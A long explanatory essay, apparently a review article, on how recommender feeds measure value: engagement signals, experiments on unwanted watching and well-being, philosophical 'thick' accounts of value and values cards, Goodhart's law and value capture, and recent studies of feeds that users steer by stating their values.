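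*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) still lists feedback that doesn't come from behaviour and optimising for long-term outcomes among the field's open problems.

### Cutting unwanted watching

A simpler approach is to stop rewarding engagement that people seem not to want. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) study two states between interest in an item and rejection of it. Hesitation means being unsure and needing time to decide, and tolerance means continuing for a while with something that turns out to be unwanted. Most systems record both as successful clicks.

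In the first survey, 94 per cent of 5,556 people said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In a second, with 2,879 people, 59 per cent said they felt frustrated or that their time had been wasted when they lost interest in something after spending a long time on it. About 70 per cent said they would eventually leave a platform where this kept happening. The respondents came from a Chinese website for software developers, and people often keep using services they say they will leave. But records from Kuaishou and the shopping site Taobao were consistent with the survey answers. People who often clicked without buying, or watched less of each video than usual, were more likely to be less active the following week.

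The researchers then ran four tests on a Chinese video service, each for seven days with 80,000 people in the experimental group. The service's ranking model had been trained to treat every click as a success. In the new version, a click counted as a full success only if the person watched a larger share of the video than they did on average. In two tests, the model treated the other clicks as failures, and in the other two it treated them as weak successes.

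| Clicks followed by little watching | Change in next-day retention | Change in time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, first test | +0.67% | −1.18% |
| Counted as failures, second test | +0.36% | −1.28% |
| Counted as weak successes, first test | +0.15% | +0.03% |
| Counted as weak successes, second test | +0.58% | −1.77% |

In three of the four tests, people spent less time on the service but were more likely to return the next day. We would expect this if some of the earlier watching had been unwanted, and it would be hard to explain if more minutes always meant more value. In the fourth, the Kuaishou survey test, time spent and retention both rose, so we can't use it to separate the two.

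However, the retention results are noisy. They ranged from a fall of 1.82 per cent on one day to a rise of 2.70 per cent on another, although retention was higher on 21 of the 28 days. Zou and colleagues give no margins of error. Simple averages of their daily retention figures differ somewhat from the averages they report, though all four simple averages are still positive. They didn't ask users in these tests whether they were more satisfied, and they acknowledge that people may return out of habit.

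Their definition of unwanted watching still relies on watch time. Comparing each person's watch time with their own average is fairer than using one threshold for everybody, but the model would count it as a failure if someone found the answer they needed in the first minute of a ten-minute tutorial and stopped watching. In the 1990s, Oard and Kim criticised the assumption that longer is better, and this definition depends on a milder version of it.

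### Why well-being hardly moves

The best-documented test of whether improving the measures makes people feel better is Facebook's change of January 2018, which gave more weight to comments and other interactions between people. According to an internal document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent compared with a holdout group. A document from the following year described the effects on satisfaction with the News Feed as barely significant or not significant. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users who had the changes and those who had gone without them for six months.

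Changes to ranking usually move broad measures such as well-being or polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. An improvement of 0.05 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, a researcher needs about 6,300 people in each group. An effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000 in each group, so only the largest platforms could run a study to detect it.

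Facebook's survey of 100,000 people was large enough to detect a small average difference. If the company had split them evenly, it would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. Holdout groups are usually smaller than half the sample, which would make the survey less sensitive, but the result is still strong evidence that this change did not make the average user much happier or much more miserable within six months.

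The survey is much less informative about people who are unusually vulnerable. Diet videos, for example, are harmless to most viewers but may be very harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Suppose a change lowers well-being by 0.2 standard deviations for one user in twenty and affects no one else. The average falls by only 0.01 standard deviations, and the survey would probably miss it. Workshop participants disagreed about how common such uneven effects are. Participants from several platforms had often seen large differences by country, age or amount of use, while others thought that most changes affected everyone in about the same proportion.

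Comparing users in this way also misses effects that reach both groups. If a new ranking rewards angry posts, publishers may write more of them, and people in the holdout group will see those posts too. The experiment would then show little difference even if everybody were worse off. A test of one change to Facebook's formula also doesn't measure the effect of engagement ranking as a whole, or of having Facebook at all. These results therefore neither support nor refute critics' claim that platforms cause widespread unhappiness.

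Narrower questions are more useful for day-to-day decisions. One platform told the workshop that "a narrow scope works", because it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it very hard to raise general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts on posts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavourably with others fell by 2 per cent, while well-being did not change. A small benefit like this can be worth having even if it never shows up in a survey of life satisfaction, which also depends on health, work and family.

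Another platform suggested asking people about their last session, as a compromise between asking about one video and asking about life in general. Nora could then say whether her forty minutes had been well spent. But her single answer would have to cover both her sister's clips and the car-park arguments, and the platform would still have to guess which she had in mind.

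## What is a thick account of value, and how could a recommender use one?

Even if the app asked Nora about each video separately and she said yes to one of her sister's clips, her answer wouldn't show whether she wanted to hear more from her sister or just see more funny clips. A thick account of value would record what she cares about, in a form a system could apply to videos she hasn't seen. The idea comes from philosophy, and researchers have only recently begun turning it into software.

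### Thick concepts and strong evaluation

Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he seems to have taken the word "thick" from Ryle's and Geertz's work on description. Williams held that facts about the world determine whether a thick concept applies, and that the concept also guides action. For example, whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and people often have a reason to stop a cruel act. He thought that thin concepts such as "good" only guide action, though philosophers who believe in objective values would say that facts also determine what is good.

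For Geertz, a thick description explains what details mean in a particular culture, and many thick concepts depend on such meanings. "Chaste" has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have different concepts of it. "Connection" probably depends on culture too. In some families people show they care with a daily joke, while in others the joke would seem like a way to avoid a proper conversation. A platform that used one definition of connection for everybody would misjudge some families.

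Charles Taylor applied a similar idea to desires. Meijer (2018), in *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades*, explains that Taylor started from Frankfurt's second-order desires but distinguished two ways of judging a desire. Someone choosing between vanilla and strawberry ice cream picks the one they feel like, which Taylor called weak evaluation. Someone eating an ice cream on the beach who sees a child drowning regards saving the child as worthier, and wouldn't want to be a person who preferred the ice cream. Taylor called this strong evaluation, which judges desires as higher or lower, noble or base, and not merely as stronger or weaker.

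This partly fills the gap in Frankfurt's account, which gave no reason to think one desire wiser than another. Taylor holds that the standards we use in strong evaluation don't depend on what we happen to want. If Nora stops liking vanilla, she has no reason to keep choosing it, but if she stopped caring about her sister, she would probably see that as a failing and not just a change of taste. Critics reply that feeling bound by a moral demand doesn't prove that the demand is justified. Taylor answers that we can't make sense of our lives without such judgments, which may be true without showing that any particular judgment is right. A recommender could use his distinction without settling this dispute, because it would only need to identify which desires the user regards as worthier.

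### Can a thick concept be split in two?

A scoring formula treats value as a description, such as a predicted comment, and a weight. If thick concepts have the same two parts, a platform could add "connection" to its formula by finding a description that fits the concept and giving that description a positive weight.

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn thought that the description and evaluation in a thick concept can be separated. On a simple version of their view, calling someone rude describes them as causing offence by showing a lack of respect, and adds that this is bad. Blackburn argued that we need to separate the two to criticise concepts we have inherited. His example is men who call grown women "cute", which he takes to express admiration for an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to this, he said, we have to distinguish the appearance from the admiration. Philosophers who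 disagree can reply that we may reject the admiration without being able to split the concept completely.

John McDowell and Williams denied that a concept like "lewd" can be separated into a neutral description and an evaluation. McDowell imagines an outsider who can't understand a close-knit community's moral outlook. If "lewd" were a neutral description plus disapproval, the outsider could learn the description and predict which new acts the community would call lewd. McDowell thinks nobody could do this without understanding why the community disapproves. He concludes that no neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the concept.

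Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed a compromise in 2009. On their analysis, to call an act courageous is to say that it is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of harm, for the sake of goods that outweigh it. The concept still has separate neutral and evaluative parts, but we have to judge which goals are good before we can tell which acts are courageous. An outsider who knew only the neutral part still couldn't predict how the community would use the word.

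A platform with only its logs is much like McDowell's outsider. Suppose it defines connection as time spent on videos from relatives. An uncle who forwards forty chain messages a day would then count for more than a sister who sends one joke. The platform could add a rule against chain messages, but it would soon need another for relatives who send videos to start an argument. McDowell would expect such rules to keep failing in new cases. Elstein and Hurka would too, unless someone judged which exchanges were good for the people involved.

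A platform can still use scores with a thick account of value. If someone who understands what connection means to Nora judges two videos, the platform can record those judgments as 0.9 and 0.2 and sort by them. A classifier trained on many such judgments might predict new ones well, because it would have learned from people who share the outlook. The dispute casts doubt on the easier method of counting a behaviour that usually accompanies connection.

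### The case against preferences and plain text

Edelman and colleagues bring these ideas to AI in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They object that a preference ordering mixes values with everything else that affects a choice. If someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, the ordering is the same whether they are ambitious or under pressure from others.

Orderings also leave out reasons. An ordering can record that Nora ranks honesty above tact, but not that she values honesty because it lets people trust her. If two groups disagree about removing offensive posts, their rankings differ just as they would over a matter of taste. One group may be worried about free debate and the other about human dignity. They could argue about these concerns and perhaps reach agreement, but the rankings don't record them.

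Shared customs are also hard to model as individual preferences. An audience claps because that is how people there show appreciation. A model that represents this as a private reward each person gets from clapping leaves out that shared meaning.

An economist could answer that preferences can include all of this if we describe the options in enough detail. Nora might prefer "a joke from my sister that I can answer" to "the same joke from a stranger". Theorists dealt with Sen's example of the dinner guest and the last apple the same way. Edelman and colleagues accept that preferences can technically represent concern for others and social roles, but say that representing reasons would require "impractically large" sets of possible situations.

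Size matters because a feed can produce millions of possible comparisons. Suppose a feed has 500 candidate videos, and five yes-or-no facts could affect how much Nora values watching each one, such as whether she knows the sender and whether she is tired. That makes 500 × 2⁵ = 16,000 possible viewings and about 128 million pairs to compare. If she says that knowing the sender matters most, her answer settles half of those comparisons.

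But economists also break options into features and assign a value to each, so they don't have to ask about every pair of options either. The disagreement is mainly about how to choose the features. Edelman and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the right questions without some idea of what values are. Their argument is convincing, but it means that a good preference model and a thick model might be quite similar.

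The other common method is to write values in ordinary language and let a language model interpret them. Companies already guide chatbots with written principles such as "be helpful", and a user could tell a feed, "Show me things that help me feel connected." People find such instructions easy to write and change. Thick words can also be easy to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* describes the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse's claim that even toddlers can know how to obey "Be kind to your brother".

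Edelman and colleagues call this method "values-as-text" when nothing beyond the words determines what a value is or how values relate. They contrast it with law, which also uses words but has precedents and procedures for interpreting them. In their example, a student asks a chatbot for the answers to a take-home exam. "Be helpful" could mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining only the ideas. The chatbot has to work out which meaning applies, and may decide differently next time.

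Plain text can also include things that aren't values. One project that asked the public for chatbot principles ended up with "The AI should be fun." Other people contribute political slogans, which they may use to express a considered view about public safety or just to signal which side they are on. If an AI system suggests the wording during a long conversation, it's hard to tell the user's own wishes from suggestions the user merely accepted.

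Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, admit that a vague instruction such as "be wise" could work, because a language model may already have learned a lot about what wisdom requires in different situations. They worry that nobody could check which values the model was using, or whether these were the best available or just the average of its training data. This worry partly applies to thick models too, because a language model also has to interpret the words they use.

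### Four ways to add structure

Edelman and colleagues set three requirements for a better model. It should separate values from other signals such as tastes, fads and addictions, so that a platform can't easily mistake compulsive scrolling for connection. It should represent what people value together, such as trust within a community. It should also help people apply their values in new situations and trace each decision back to something they endorsed.

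They then describe four ways of giving a model this structure, which many theories combine. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Way of adding structure | Question it asks | Example from Nora's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict what counts as a value | Is this part of living well, or only a means to something else? | Joking with her sister counts, but videos loading quickly doesn't |
| Tie it to practices | Do people live by it, or accept it as a reason for acting? | The sisters have swapped jokes for years |
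| Test its fitness | Does it still make sense for other people and in other situations? | Answering friends who write helps both sides, in good weeks and bad |
| Require improvement | Does it correct an earlier value, or balance two that conflict? | Being there for a few people may correct a wish to keep up with everyone |

The fitness test draws partly on the philosopher David Velleman, who suggests values are considerations that remain beneficial from many points of view, as honesty tends to. Social contract theorists similarly look for norms that people could justify to one another. The improvement test follows Taylor and the philosopher Ruth Chang. For example, if honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may explain when each should come first.

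Somebody has to choose these tests, which is the same objection Edelman and colleagues raised to methods for cleaning up preferences. They answer that the tests work like a grammar, which constrains how people form sentences without determining what they say. This is a fair reply to the fear that a platform would impose its own values, since Nora could value friendship, solitude or religious devotion under the same rules. But the improvement test goes further than a grammar, because it ranks some values above others.

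The rules could also exclude too much. Edelman and colleagues list tastes alongside addictions as things a model should keep separate from values, yet taste is a large part of what people want an entertainment app to serve. Nora's preference for one comedian over another may have nothing to do with the kind of person she wants to be, but a feed that ignored it would serve her badly. A thick model therefore seems better suited to guiding a ranking based on taste than to replacing it.

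### From an interview to a values card

In 2024, Klingefjord and two colleagues published the most detailed attempt to put this into practice. All three also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, so the main evidence for thick models comes from people who advocate them. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* describes a wider group of more than 30 researchers committed to the project.

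Klingefjord and colleagues borrow Taylor's idea that a value is a criterion that people use to make choices and that isn't merely instrumental. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants one that is open and feels intimate. They care about the opening hours only because they want to eat there, but intimacy is part of what they value in the friendship. The researchers acknowledge that the line between these two kinds of criteria is a bit vague.

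To make the criteria concrete, they ask what a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. They call each answer an "attentional policy" and keep only those that the person considers part of living well. They define a value as a set of these policies that people often use together. A "values card" lists the policies in a value under a title and a short summary.

This format can distinguish between people who use the same word for different things. The paper gives three cards for honesty. One person looks for doubts about the evidence behind a claim, a second for ways the listener could misunderstand it, and a third for a bodily sense of whether they mean what they are saying.

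A chatbot based on GPT-4 conducts the interviews. If someone starts with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good the rule is meant to protect, or what they paid attention to at a time when they lived by it. If they can't think of such a time, it can ask about somebody they admire. For instance, some participants at first wanted a chatbot to tell a girl considering an abortion that the Bible forbids it. After the interview, they paid attention to whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience, and how her choice related to her own faith.

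Participants can edit the card until they are satisfied, but some may still accept a well-phrased card that isn't quite what they meant. Edelman and colleagues raise the same problem about plain text.

### Which value is wiser?

When different people's cards conflict, Klingefjord and colleagues ask which value is wiser in a particular situation. They don't want to settle the conflict by a vote, because the most popular value may not be the best one. By their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B. This may be because A clarifies what mattered about B, or because it balances B against other concerns.

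GPT-4 writes short stories in which an invented person moves from one value to another. Each participant reads three of these and answers "yes", "no" or "not sure" to whether the person became wiser. If a majority answer "yes", the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one and note the situation it applies to, such as advising someone in distress. The values and arrows make up a "moral graph".

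To find the wisest values for a situation, they use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages by the links between them. Suppose participants judge value C wiser than each of three other values, and value D wiser than C. Three arrows point to C and only one points to D, so simply counting arrows would put C first. In a standard version of PageRank, each value starts with 1 point. If it has a single arrow leading to a wiser value, that wiser value also receives 85 per cent of its points:

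points for C = 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55
points for D = 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 = 4.02

D comes first because it benefits from the support for C. A value that few people think of can therefore reach the top if others recognise it as an improvement. But the result may depend heavily on one arrow. If participants were wrong to judge D wiser than C, D would deserve only 1 point. The method also assumes that if D is wiser than C, and C is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B. Klingefjord and colleagues found that this seemed to hold over one step but say it needs more research.

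### A trial with 500 Americans

The researchers tried the method with 500 people, chosen to represent the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Participants picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot, and described what the chatbot should consider when answering. In one, a Christian girl was considering an abortion. In another, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third asked what weapons rioters used in the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

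Half the participants finished within 15 minutes, and 97 per cent got a values card. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 85 values and 100 arrows. The judgments of wisdom formed only one small loop in the graph.

Afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt that the process had represented them well. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent agreed that theirs had ended up in a fair position. Edelman and colleagues describe this as agreement that both the process and the output were fair. But the question was only about the position of each person's own value, and people could think that fair without having a view of the whole graph. The result is still impressive, because they had just seen that others ranked a different value above theirs.

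The method also scored better on all the relevant questions than Pol.is did with similar groups. Pol.is is a platform where people vote on one another's written statements.

Evidence that the method finds expertise is weaker and comes from one value on one question. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had had or considered an abortion. As the researchers added more judgments, it rose to the top when they ranked values by PageRank but slipped slightly when they counted votes.

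Participants were also about as likely to endorse a card written for a different question (38.3 per cent) as one written for their own (38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the cards carry over to new situations, but the cards could also be so general that they suit almost anything. Another possible explanation is that the software had selected cards that resembled the participant's own.

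A larger doubt is that participants may have been agreeing with a persuasive piece of writing, since Klingefjord and colleagues designed the stories to make each change of value look like a gain in wisdom. They recognise this risk and suggest replacing the stories with real accounts of how people's values changed. Another check would be to have GPT-4 write a story for the same change in reverse and see whether people still preferred the original direction.

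The trial was about chatbot answers, not feeds, and the researchers had not trained a model on the graph when they published. *Full-Stack Alignment* lists "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" among the problems with thick models.

### A hypothetical feed

In an invented example of how a feed might use the method, Nora watches friends' videos for an hour on Sunday. A system that ranks by watch time would count that hour as evidence that she wants more of these videos, particularly long ones.

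Suppose the app asks what she got out of the hour, and she answers that she likes to stay connected. At this point it has only text. It asks about a moment when she felt connected, and she mentions a video of her friend Amir burning a cake. She had taught him the recipe, so she wrote back to tease him. After a few more questions, the app drafts a card and she edits it to read:

- moments in a friend's life when I know the story behind them
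- chances to answer with something that only I would say
- signs that a friend could do with hearing from me

She deletes a line about picture quality, because picture quality helps her see the cake but isn't part of friendship. A language model then checks four new posts against the card.

| Post | Predicted viewing time | Knows the story | Can answer personally | Friend may want to hear from her |
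|---|---|---|---|---|
| A former classmate's wedding film | 6 minutes | No | No | No |
| A stranger's cookery video | 4 minutes | No | No | No |
| Amir's second attempt at the cake | 1 minute | Yes | Yes | No |
| A friend's photo from a hospital waiting room | 12 seconds | No | Yes | Yes |

Ranking by watch time would put the wedding film first and the hospital photo last. Ranking by the card would tie Amir's cake and the hospital photo for first, since each meets two criteria and the other posts meet none. The app could break the tie with a moral graph. If Nora has agreed that being there when it counts is wiser than sharing a joke when a friend may be in trouble, the hospital photo comes first. The card could even lead the app to suggest that she phone her friend, a suggestion that would not come from predicting watch time. On a Tuesday night when she only wants to unwind, the card might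 not apply, and the app could go back to ranking by taste.

This would be much harder in a real app. The app would have to read Nora's messages, or ask her, to find out that she had taught Amir the recipe. The language model might treat every photo of a hospital as a request for help. People may also refuse to be interviewed by an app, given how few answered even Kuaishou's one-tap question.

### Can people game a thick score?

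Once the app counts how many of the card's criteria a post meets, it has a number to maximise, and Goodhart's law can apply. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart had observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

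*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind this, which David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant had identified the year before. All four could affect Nora's feed. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so some posts come first only because the language model overrated them. In extremal Goodhart, a system pushes the measure so far that its usual link with the goal no longer holds. Nora might like to know when a friend is in trouble, but not want a feed made up entirely of friends' crises. In causal Goodhart, raising the measure doesn't advance the goal. For example, the app could put a suggested reply under every post, so that each one appeared to offer a chance to answer. In adversarial Goodhart, other people exploit the measure. For example, an advertiser could write posts that sound like a friend who needs help.

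How much damage this does depends on the errors in the measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the measure as

M = G + ξ

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If the goal and the errors both follow bell curves, choosing the items with the highest scores still helps, although the measure gradually becomes less informative among the top items. If very large errors are much more common than a bell curve would predict, they can account for most of the highest scores, and pushing the measure further can make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that in such cases it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of the candidates than

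√(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the measure and the goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this is about half the candidates, and with 0.99 it is 14 per cent. A feed that shows 10 posts out of 500 selects only 2 per cent, so it would need a correlation of about 0.9998. Real measures, such as the predicted survey answers in the previous section, are nowhere near this accurate.

Goodhart's law doesn't always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes cases in which a measure stays informative however hard a system optimises it, and the goal rises to its maximum. But a platform would need to know what the errors in its measure looked like before it could assume it was in one of these cases.

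Klingefjord and colleagues think a moral graph would reduce the problem, because each value applies only in certain situations and the system can't push it everywhere. They also argue that the values in the graph are closer to what people care about than preferences are. They accept that a system could still push a value too far within one situation.

Another advantage of a card is that Nora could read it. If her feed filled with crises, she could see which line the app was taking too far and change it, whereas a record of sixty minutes gives her nothing to correct. But editing the card wouldn't stop the advertiser, and a language model that judges what a post means may be easier to fool with words than a timer is.

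### When people adopt the score as their own

Goodhart's law describes how a measure stops tracking a goal, but people may also change their goal to match the measure. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a couple on a long holiday in Europe who wore Fitbits to count their steps. They wouldn't go to the opera with a friend because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached the day's target.

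Nguyen defines value capture as something that happens to people whose values are rich, subtle or still forming when they are in a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, often a number. That version comes to dominate their decisions without their adapting it, or, as Nguyen put it in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), "the simplified version takes over." One example is joining Twitter to meet people and have fun, then caring more about likes and followers.

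Nguyen's main objection is that ready-made values fit people badly. People usually find out what suits them by pursuing a goal for a while and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable trying to advance to harder and harder climbs. Looking for elegant climbs and doing them with control worked much better. A fixed target makes this kind of adjustment harder, even for people who adopted the target willingly.

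Thick models are also at risk. A values card is explicit, and a moral graph merges similar cards so that many people can share one. If Nora's app gave her a weekly connection score, she might start answering friends to keep the score up. Nguyen calls it "application capture" when people keep describing a value in the same words but use a metric to judge whether they are living up to it. This would be hard to spot in Nora because she would still sincerely say that she cared about her friends.

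Using a metric doesn't have to lead to capture. Nguyen has no objection to someone who counts steps for a few months, asks whether they feel any better, and drops the target if they don't. An app could make this easier by hiding the score and regularly inviting Nora to rewrite her card. After a month she might find that she loves hearing from three friends and feels burdened by the rest, and narrow the card to those three. But a card that fitted her better would be less useful to a company that wanted to add up connection across millions of users, because "connection" would mean something different for each of them.

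## Do feeds ranked by what people say they value serve them better?

Researchers have built feeds that people can steer by choosing values or describing what they want, and several large platforms now offer similar controls. In tests, people could usually tell when a feed followed their instructions, and they tended to prefer feeds based on an interview about what they wanted. But the longest of these tests lasted ten days, which is too short to show whether such feeds leave people better off.

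### Sliders for basic values

Milli and colleagues had only simulated a Twitter feed based on people's answers. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people re-rank their own X feeds, using the 19 basic values from Epstein and colleagues' audit. A language model, GPT-4o, gives each post a score for every value, from 0 if the post doesn't support it to 6 if it supports it strongly. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). The system then ranks posts by

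score = sum over the 19 values of (user's weight × post's score for that value)

If two posts tie, they stay in X's order.

In an invented example, X ranks a stranger's prank first, a former colleague's promotion second and a neighbour's appeal for hospice volunteers third. One user, Nora, sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.25 and pleasure to −0.5. Another, Leo, sets achievement to 1 and caring to −1. Both leave their other values at 0.

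| Post, in X's order | Caring | Achievement | Pleasure | Nora's total | Leo's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 0 | 0 | 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Promotion | 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Hospice appeal | 6 | 1 | 0 | 6.25 | −5 |

Nora's feed reverses X's order. Leo's puts the promotion first and the hospice appeal last.

The model was reasonably accurate. On 4,562 posts that people had already labelled, the model's scores differed from the average human score by 0.95 points, while a single person's scores differed from the average of the others' scores by 1.07.

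The researchers then tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by one of their values. In the first experiment, 141 American users filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw four pairs of 20-post feeds. In each pair, one feed was in X's order and the other was ranked by a value the user held strongly. Users said which feed contained more of that value, and chose correctly 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They recognised caring in about 90 per cent of trials, but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

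In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed several. This is a practical problem because most people care about more than one thing, and they can't easily correct a feed if they can't tell whether it is following their settings.

Both experiments took place in a single session and tested whether people could recognize the values in a feed, not whether they benefited from it. Someone may correctly identify the feed with more caring in it and still find it dull. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between X's order and the order produced by people's settings, and concluded that X's ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. But sorting posts by length might also produce a correlation near zero, so the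 difference between the feeds isn't evidence that the new ones were better.

### A library of 78 values

Nineteen values may be too few or too abstract to describe what someone wants from a feed. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, offered 78, drawn from six existing lists, including Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a set of community values from Reddit. They began with 145 values and removed those that a single post can't express, such as diversity of content. They also merged values that tended to appear in the same posts, which kept the list manageable but, they acknowledge, may have combined values some people consider distinct.

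A browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's X feed, and a language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 for every value the user has chosen. The extension multiplies each score by the weight the user gave that value, adds up the results for each post and reorders the feed by these totals. The whole process takes five to ten seconds.

Twelve people tried the extension during interviews of 30 to 45 minutes. They used one of the six lists first and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. Several liked seeing the effect of a change immediately. One participant's first settings brought up a lot of political posts, so they worked out which values might be responsible and changed them.

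In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes. The researchers gave 44 of them the full library and the others a single list. People with the full library gave less weight to some broad values. Their average weight on equality, for example, was 0.07, compared with 0.50 for people with a single list. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the larger library let people be more precise, perhaps by choosing tolerance or compassion instead.

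That may be right, but people with the full library set weights for about 38 values on average, nearly half of the library, in ten minutes, so they may have given each one little attention. In the slider experiments, people found it harder to recognise their feed once they had changed more than one value, so people using the full library probably couldn't follow the effects of changing 38. The library experiment compared the full library only with shorter lists, so it also can't show whether either is better than X's own ranking.

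Both systems score the values a post expresses, which may have little to do with what the post does for the reader. "True friendship" was among the values people most often wanted more of. A stranger's tribute to a lifelong friend would probably score 2 for true friendship, and a silly clip from Nora's sister would probably score 0, although only the clip helps Nora keep up a friendship.

### An interview about the feed

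People can explain more in their own words than with sliders, but they often leave out things that matter to them. Someone who asks for "funny posts" may not think to mention how much sarcasm they can stand. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this an "articulation gap" and use a chatbot interview to close it.

The chatbot first asks what the feed is for, then which topics belong in it, and finally what makes a post good or bad. It offers examples and borderline cases, and asks how important each preference is. One participant had written only that they wanted unbiased, well-sourced news. After the interview, their description included preferences for a calm tone, brief background and a link to a reputable source, and against posts with too many statistics.

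A language model first uses the description to remove posts that are irrelevant or that the user has ruled out, then to rate the rest for quality. When the researchers combined the two steps, posts on unwanted topics could score highly because they met the user's other wishes. A weighted sum has the same weakness, since enough points for humour can outweigh a firm request to avoid a subject.

The researchers tested the interview on 400 Americans in sessions of about 40 minutes. Everyone first described a feed without help. Half then had the interview, and the other half wrote a second description after reading advice that covered the same issues. Participants rated the top 20 posts from each of their two feeds and said which feed they preferred.

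Among those who had the interview, 48 per cent preferred the feed it produced, 29 per cent preferred the one from their unaided description and 23 per cent were neutral. They also wanted more of the posts in the interview feed. Those who had only the written advice were split almost evenly, so the interview's advantage probably didn't come just from having a second try. The people who benefited most had left a lot out of their first description.

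This is better evidence than participants' approval of their own values cards, because people judged the posts and not just a flattering summary of their wishes. Still, more than half did not prefer the interview feed, and they were comparing it with their own first attempt, not an engagement ranking. The posts came from a fixed collection of 20,000 from the social network Bluesky. Participants also couldn't ask for posts from people they knew, so Nora couldn't have asked for her sister's.

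### Reflection while watching

Even a good description goes out of date, and people forget to revise it. The tool tested in *Compass*, the small ten-day study of YouTube Shorts, therefore prompts people for brief reflections while they watch. If someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the tool may suggest a preference to avoid video games. If it can't determine whether a video fits an existing preference, it prompts the person to clarify. It turns the answers into a short list of what the person wants, and occasionally shows them what they have been watching.

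The tool adds videos to the feed and removes others. It also simulates the behaviour of someone with those preferences. YouTube's recommender learns from actions such as watching and liking, so the tool has to express the user's considered preferences by performing these actions on their behalf.

The 15 participants used either the full tool or a version in which they had to state their preferences and start the adjustment themselves. People with the full tool refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. Wanted videos made up 49.3 per cent of the feed with the full tool and 20.3 per cent with the other version.

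Some of that difference is unsurprising, because the tool inserted videos that matched people's preferences. With the full tool, wanted videos received 58.7 per cent of the watch time. If the feed shares are based on the number of videos, people watched each wanted video about 46 per cent longer, on average, than each unwanted one. In the other version, the difference was about 4 per cent. Reminding people of their preferences may have led them to act more in line with those preferences, which would make watch time a better measure. But the wanted videos may have been longer, and 15 people are too few to tell which explanation is right.

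### Controls on the large platforms

On 13 October 2026, Facebook began letting users describe in their own words what they want to see. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that people can add or remove interests or write to a chatbot, and that the controls cover both the main feed and Reels. When someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked about it.

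A recommender represents posts as numbers and places similar posts close together, but until recently these numbers meant nothing to users. Instagram says language models can now name a cluster of posts, such as "men's fashion". Its own version of this control, Your Algorithm, lists the topics Instagram has inferred someone is interested in and lets them add or remove some. This is better than leaving users to guess what the system has inferred, but it is limited because a topic doesn't show why someone values a post.

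Threads, another Meta service, lets people make requests of its algorithm in public posts that begin "Dear Algo", and each request lasts three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* notes that Meta did not explain how it weighs these requests against other signals or handles conflicting ones. WeRSM's *Your Social Feed Is Becoming Something You Can Negotiate* describes a private alternative, Your Algo, which Threads launched in June 2026. According to Trattner, TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters but says the topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

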